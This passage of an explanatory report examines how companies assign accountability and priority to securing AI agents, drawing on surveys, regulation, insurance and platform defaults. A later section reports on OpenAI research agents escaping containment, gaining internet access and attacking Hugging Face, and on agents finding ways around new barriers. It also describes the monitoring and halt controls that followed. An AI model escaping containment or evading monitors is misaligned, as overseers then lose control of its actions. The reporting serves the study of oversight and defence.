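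Problems with an agent could also affect who is held accountable, because leaders may distance themselves from an agent after it fails and leave the engineers to answer for it. The same person also reported both the accountability and the problems, so a builder who is angry with her managers may give gloomier answers to both questions.

An experiment could help. For example, researchers could randomly assign teams to have either an engineer alone or an engineer and a director sign off each release. Such work is rare; only two of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed included a controlled experiment, while 106 used interviews.

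There are still good reasons to expect some benefit from involving leaders. A director who will have to explain a leak has more reason to allow two extra weeks before launch and, unlike an engineer, she can usually change the date. Sekuj reports that shared accountability went together with slower, more deliberate deployment, which could be because leaders allowed more time or because careful companies do both.

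Sharing accountability can also make things worse. Smith and colleagues found that it often led to inaction when there were no clear definitions and policies setting out who had to do what. One product manager trusted that colleagues had already approved a tool because so many teams had to handle it before launch. Earlier studies had portrayed product managers as deciding ethical questions, but the ones Smith and colleagues interviewed mostly thought that senior managers did. An engineer may therefore leave a risk to the product manager, who leaves it to a director who doesn't know about it.

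These findings don't contradict Monte Carlo's, because Monte Carlo asked about explicitly shared accountability. At the shop, a director could approve the maximum refund while a named engineer builds and tests the limit. If the company only announces that everybody is responsible for the refund agent, there may still be no limit on refunds.

### Who can stop a launch?

Security and legal teams do sometimes stop agents from launching. In Frontegg's *35% of Tech Companies Are Faking AI Readiness*, a 2025 survey of 1,000 US business leaders, 44% said that security chiefs or legal teams had blocked launches of agents over safety concerns, with 36% saying this happened occasionally and 8% frequently.

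A company that stopped one agent out of 50 counts the same toward the 44% as one that stopped them all, so the figure isn't the share of launches that these teams blocked. Some of the agents may also have launched later. Frontegg sells software that controls who can log in to other software, so it benefits if companies see safety as an obstacle they can overcome with the right product. Only 18% of respondents worked in technology, and the "leaders" included analysts and consultants, so many may have known about these decisions only secondhand.

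Nearly half (49%) said that debates about what "safe" meant had delayed or ended AI projects, slightly more than reported a block. Such a debate can be useful if it reveals a real risk, but it can also delay a project simply because the company never wrote down its launch criteria.

TrendAI's *Organizations Overlook AI Risk as Governance Fails to Keep Up* (2026) also reports pressure, with 67% of 3,700 business and IT decision-makers saying they had felt pressured to approve AI despite security concerns. One in seven called the concerns "extreme" but said the organisation had overridden them to keep up with competitors and internal demand. TrendAI is the part of the security company Trend Micro that sells protection for AI systems. It commissioned the survey from Sapio, which also ran Harness's survey.

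TrendAI's *Organisations overlook AI risk as governance fails to keep up* (2026), published for Australian readers a day later, gives a higher figure: 19% of Australian respondents had extreme concerns that were overridden. Both figures are about AI in general, so the pressure could have concerned a chatbot or a forecasting tool as easily as an agent.

The 67% counts respondents who felt pressured, some of whom may still have refused to release anything unsafe. Frontegg asked more directly about releases, and 16% of its respondents admitted releasing an AI feature they weren't fully confident was safe because executives had pushed it, which is close to TrendAI's one in seven. The surveys asked different people different questions, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but both suggest that being overruled is much less common than feeling pressured.

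Competition doesn't explain all of the pressure. TrendAI's respondents described pressure from internal demand as well as from rivals, and the survey doesn't separate the two. A manager may blame competitors for a deadline that she promised her own director.

### Should security teams have a veto?

The main argument for giving a separate security team a veto is that the team doesn't share the builders' targets. The product manager loses her bonus if the refund agent launches late, but a security engineer doesn't lose his. He may also have seen the same weakness in another product, and he is more likely to know about prompt injection.

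Without formal authority, people who raise problems depend on goodwill and may risk their careers. One person Ali and colleagues interviewed said that loudly asking for "more brakes" was risky because the process had no place for it. Another left his company partly because he expected to have to tell teams to cancel launches without the seniority or protection to do so. Frequent reorganisations made informal influence even less dependable. An intern had three bosses in three months, and each change can break up relationships an adviser has spent months building.

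Advice is easy to ignore when the launch date is already fixed. An applied scientist interviewed by Ahlawat and colleagues joined a major project with three months to go and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." This happened even though the company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures.

But a security team may demand more protection than the risk justifies. People will blame it if an agent it approved leaks data, but few will notice if customers wait longer for refunds because it blocked a good one. A veto over official launches also does little about agents that employees build with their own logins. TrendAI warns that when security teams can only react to decisions from above, employees find workarounds and use AI tools that nobody has approved.

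A director at a large technology company raised another objection, telling Ali and colleagues that small teams couldn't keep auditing all of its products and that each product team had its own standards and launch reviews. He had never consulted the fairness team and said he hadn't noticed any fairness problems near a launch. Academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms, which suggests that builders' own reviews can miss problems that outsiders see.

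The case for making builders responsible is that they know which tools the agent uses and can change the design before other work depends on it. Several people whom Ali and colleagues interviewed had good experiences when they joined a project at the idea stage, but late suggestions caused a scramble before launch. At the shop, a builder could put the refund limit into the payment tool on the first day, while a security reviewer who finds it missing in the last week can only ask for a delay.

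Some specialists don't want the final say. Many of those Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed thought their main contribution was good analysis and that they lacked the background to decide a product's direction. One was frustrated when teams compromised ethics for speed, but still thought product managers should decide, because a model also has to be useful and affordable. That view is reasonable for ordinary trade-offs, but less convincing when the harm would fall on people outside the company, whom the product manager has less reason to consider.

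Companies can combine the two approaches. In the more established programmes that Ahlawat and colleagues describe, legal and policy staff flagged high-risk products, and named reviewers approved them at several stages. Teams had to make essential changes before release but could schedule slower, less urgent ones for later. Because builders expected the review, they had to think about possible harms in advance. The formal reviews also gave ethics staff more power in negotiations, although product teams still owned the products and disputes continued.

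A veto seems most useful for rare, serious harms that won't show up in a quarterly target, while builders can better handle routine limits. It also needs written conditions, or people will argue about what "safe" means at every launch. The shop's security team could require a cap on refunds and a test with hostile emails, and let the builders decide how to meet both. The product manager would then have a reason to look for the weakness at the start of the quarter, when a two-week fix wouldn't cost her the bonus.

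## What makes security and oversight a higher priority?

A company needs a reason to make security and oversight a higher priority, such as a law, a customer's contract, an insurer's terms or a public failure. It can then change a product manager's bonus or give its security team a veto. A supplier can also build a control into its platform, so builders get it whatever their priorities are.

Most of the evidence about these causes is correlational. To show that a law has an effect, researchers would need to compare companies before and after it begins, ideally alongside similar companies that it doesn't cover. Nobody seems to have published such a study of agents.

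### Regulated companies plan more oversight

In Cleanlab's survey of 95 leaders, 42% of those in regulated companies planned to add oversight features such as approvals and review controls, compared with 16% in unregulated companies. Cleanlab doesn't say how many respondents were in each group, but if 45 worked in regulated companies and 50 didn't, the percentages would represent 19 and 8 people.

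With the 45–50 split, the 95% interval for the 26-point gap is about 9 to 44 points. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, but its true size could be much smaller or larger than 26 points.

Regulation may not be the cause. Banks and hospitals hold sensitive data and can lose a lot from a single mistake, so many would want a person to approve an agent's actions even without a regulator. Regulated companies were also more likely to update their agents' underlying software at least every three months (70%, compared with 41% of unregulated companies). A team that keeps replacing parts of its agent has more reason to check the agent's work and more opportunities to add a review feature.

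The figures also describe plans, which a team may drop when a deadline approaches. In the whole sample, somewhere between 16% and 42% planned approval features, while over 60% planned to improve observability, which also helps with reliability.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act will make controls such as logging, human oversight and protection against attacks compulsory for "high-risk" systems, which include software that screens job applicants or scores people's credit. Most of these duties were due to begin in August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since July postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as toys and lifts.

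For the builder of a recruitment agent, the first postponement moves the legal deadline by 16 months, or about five quarterly targets. Suppose she could add approval and logging features now for £20,000, or rebuild the agent to include them in 2027 for £50,000. If the law were her only reason to add them, waiting would be cheaper on average only if the chance of never needing them were above 60%. A longer wait raises that chance, because the company may drop the product in the meantime. She may also suspect that legislators will postpone the deadline again.

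The refund agent probably isn't high-risk, so neither date affects it. Data-protection law already applies if the agent leaks a customer's address, but that law doesn't specify how the shop should limit refunds.

Other rules apply to the developers of the most powerful models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company manages risks covered by the AI Act and by California's law on frontier models. A shop that rents one of these models doesn't take on the developer's duties. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, calls on governments to go further and require developers, companies that deploy AI, and users to secure the systems they control. That would include the shop, but it is only a proposal.

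### Advice without legal force

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the US cyber-security agency, announced joint guidance with the US National Security Agency and the cyber-security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. The guidance is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate publishes. The agencies divide the risks of agents into five categories and illustrate each with a scenario:

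| Category | Main concern | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs | An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a procurement agent, then uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments |
| Design and configuration | Builders choose insecure components or settings | A support agent relies on permission checks from when it started, so an attacker who controls one component can reach customer accounts, billing and refunds |
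| Behaviour | An agent acts in ways its builders didn't intend | An insider asks an agent that installs updates to "clean up" the firewall logs, and it deletes them |
| Structural | Faults spread between connected agents and tools | Agents keep passing each other unclear tasks, accept invented results as true and select a malicious tool |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace an action to its cause | Several agents contribute to a payment, and their separate logs don't show which one made the mistake |

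The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. But in Pan and colleagues' survey, most deployed agents retrieved restricted data, and their builders mainly wanted higher productivity. The survey ended six months before the guidance came out, and many of these builders would have to change their agents considerably to follow it.

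The guidance is voluntary, with no deadline or penalty, and its disclaimer says readers should not treat it as legal advice. It contains more than a hundred recommended practices, which is a lot for a builder with two weeks until launch. One of them, sorting the agent's possible actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, would help her decide where to start.

Voluntary guidance can still give security engineers something to cite when a product manager calls their concerns exaggerated. Customers can also make parts of it binding by copying them into a contract. There seems to be no public count of how many builders use the guidance, so its effect on their priorities is unknown.

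Digital Policy Alert's *Guidance on secure adoption of agentic artificial intelligence systems in cyber defence* (2026) records that the Australian agency published further guidance on 24 July, following tests by OpenAI.

### What business leaders want before they trust an agent

In August 2026, Caylent, which helps companies use Amazon's cloud services, published a survey of 200 senior business leaders in the United States and Canada. All were exploring agents for software engineering or cloud operations. Redmond Channel Partner's *Enterprise AI Agents Move Into Production, Putting Guardrails in the Spotlight* reports that 98% would let an agent change live systems on its own under specific conditions. The other four leaders said no safeguards would be enough.

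Caylent also asked what would speed up adoption of agents, and 83% rated stronger guardrails at least as highly as more intelligent models. The guardrails included security scans, approval gates, audit logs, limits set by company policy and rollback, according to Campus Technology's *Agentic AI Moves from Pilot Phase to Production*. They also included automated testing and quality checks, which many builders would want for reliability alone.

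The 83% includes leaders who rated guardrails and intelligence equally. If most of the 83% gave that answer, few leaders put guardrails first. Randall Hunt, Caylent's chief technology officer, still concludes that the remaining question is "authority, not accuracy". The survey is too weak to support that conclusion, and Caylent benefits if companies want help with controls.

The leaders were more specific about incidents in live systems. 30.5% wanted an agent to raise the alarm and a person to decide what to do, 23.5% wanted the agent to try a repair that a person could override, and only 8.5% wanted it to handle everything and leave people to review the incident afterwards. A builder working for one of these leaders would probably have to provide some form of human oversight, whatever priority she gave it herself.

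The leaders most often named security teams (54.5%) as an internal obstacle to adoption, followed by compliance and risk teams (48%) and legal and procurement teams (34.5%). Only 16% named engineers. These figures fit the idea that oversight often becomes urgent for builders when another department refuses to approve an agent without it. But a leader who calls security staff an obstacle may want to overrule them rather than meet their conditions.

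All these answers are stated preferences, and survey respondents can ask for guardrails without having to pay for them. Contracts would be better evidence, especially if researchers could see which safeguards customers paid extra for or which suppliers they rejected. Large customers have more power to insist on safeguards, which may be one reason large firms ranked security higher in LangChain's survey. Governments can also set conditions for their own agents. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, for example, asks for kill switches and rollback.

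### Liability and insurance

Liability law can make a company pay for losses that would otherwise fall on other people, and in Gordon and Loeb's investment model a company spends more on security when it bears more of the loss. The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024 treats software as a product and gives member states until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. People can claim compensation if a defective product injures them, damages their property or destroys their personal data, and weak cybersecurity can count as a defect. But a breach of privacy alone isn't enough, so a customer whose address was revealed by the refund agent would probably have to rely on data-protection law instead.

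Insurance could make security more visible in a company's accounts. In the earlier example, the shop could fix its agent's weakness for £2,000. Suppose an insurer charges £6,000 a year to cover leaks, but only £1,000 if the shop fixes the weakness and passes a test. After paying for the fix, the shop saves £3,000 in the first year, even if no leak would have happened. If the premium comes out of the product manager's budget, she has a reason to make the fix this quarter.

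An insurer that charged £6,000 either way would have the opposite effect, because the shop would pay for the fix and the insurer would keep most of the benefit. The insurer therefore needs a reliable way to check the control. It also considers only losses it might have to pay, so a customer's loss doesn't affect the premium if the customer can't claim against the shop. Insurance could work this way in principle, but there seems to be little public evidence that insurers' conditions have changed how builders design agents.

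### What OpenAI changed after a failure

In September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October while it investigated, and closed the gap with two independent layers of protection.

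KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company had resumed training and internal use by 23 October. On 18 November, it published fuller rules in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers three stages: research, use by staff and release to the public. A model can move to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. The new rules for research have three main parts, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report:

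- **Containment:** OpenAI trains its frontier models without a connection to the internet, behind several separate barriers. Its strongest models continually test those barriers.
- **Monitoring:** Software monitors everything these models produce. If it detects that a model has reached the internet, it alerts security staff and stops the job automatically.
- **Halting:** Staff can stop a research job from a central system, which cuts off the model's output within 35 seconds of the order. If the central system itself fails, the output also stops.

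The halt rule addresses a weakness in the September response. Monitoring software detected the problem within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. The 35 seconds start when someone gives the order, so they don't include the time staff need to decide. The automatic stop matters more in a case like this because it doesn't depend on that decision.

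This is stronger evidence than the survey comparisons because the changes followed an event with a known date and addressed the gap it exposed, and OpenAI itself linked the two. The company also accepted 11 days without training or evaluating its most capable models, and its earlier monitoring changes had already raised its computing costs, as the title of The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* indicates.

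The case also shows that fixes made after one failure may not prevent another. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) notes that OpenAI had strengthened its test environments in August, after its agents broke out of one in July and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Those improvements did not prevent the September failure. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how its agents found further ways around the barriers when the company tested its newer containment. It is too early to tell whether the November rules will work better.

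The July attack wasn't the only reason for the August changes. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). It had also decided that an unreleased model posed a "Critical" cyber-security risk, and its policy required a pause at that level.

Most builders work on a much smaller scale, and a failure in their company may change little. In Harness's survey, 87% of respondents reported an agent-related security event in the past year, but only 33% had an instant kill switch, so at least 54% had experienced an event and still lacked the switch. Many of those events were probably minor. OpenAI's failures were public and involved its most capable models, so it had more reason than most companies to respond.

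### Controls that come with the platform

OpenAI's halt system is part of the platform that runs its models, so it protects even researchers who forget to write a stop function or don't think they need one. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI also generally requires staff who use its coding agent, Codex, to leave on a feature that checks for risky actions.

A platform can do the same for builders outside the company. Suppose 1,000 shops build refund agents on the same service, which offers an optional rule that no refund can exceed the original payment. If 30% of the shops turn the rule on, 300 have the limit, but if the service turns it on for everyone and 10% turn it off, 900 do. In this invented example, the number of shops with the limit triples without any builder ranking security higher.

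Safer defaults would particularly help builders who assume that reputable services are secure, as some independent developers in Zhang and colleagues' study did. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that, by default, agents keep detailed logs and stop to refer uncertain cases to a person.

Many builders leave a control out when they have to choose whether to include it. For example, Zhou and colleagues found open tool servers, although many of these were harmless demonstrations. Anthropic has made automated review the default for new Claude Code sessions on some plans, but measuring the effect would require comparing how many users had it on before and after the change. No such comparison seems to exist for the main agent-building tools.

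Builders can often switch off a default, and they are more likely to do so if it constantly interrupts them. A platform also can't supply every limit. It can stop a refund from exceeding the original payment, but only the shop can decide that an employee must approve any refund above £100. A shop that relies on the platform for every limit may never add that rule.

### Paperwork without protection

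A common objection to regulation is that it makes companies write documents without making their agents safer. A shop could satisfy a rule that requires a refund policy by writing one and filing it, while its agent continued to issue refunds of any amount to any card. Deng and colleagues' review describes the same problem.

OpenAI had detailed safety documents before its failures in July and September. Its May 2026 framework deals mainly with released models and covers internal ones only in some cases. The main model in the July attack was an internal research model that the company never intended to release. A thorough document may therefore give little protection against a danger largely outside its scope.

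Rules can require evidence that a control works, though. A regulator or customer could require the shop to send its agent 50 fraudulent emails and report how many succeed. That requirement is harder to satisfy with paperwork, but passing the test doesn't prove the agent is safe. Even if all 50 emails fail, up to about 6% of similar ones could still succeed, and a fraudster can keep trying new wording. A cap in the payment tool is simpler to test, because an inspector can request a £400 refund on a £40 kettle and see whether the tool blocks it.

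Documents can also be useful when they commit a company to a specific action. OpenAI's internal policy already required it to pause development if a model reached the "Critical" level, and on 18 August the company announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published during the September pause, argued that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing such training. OpenAI admitted that it was still working towards full safety cases, which set out evidence and arguments about risk.

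A written requirement also gives inspectors an agreed standard. Inspectors at the US Department of Agriculture used one to identify 73 AI systems that officials had put into operation without authorisation. The rule hadn't prevented this, so it also needed enforcement.
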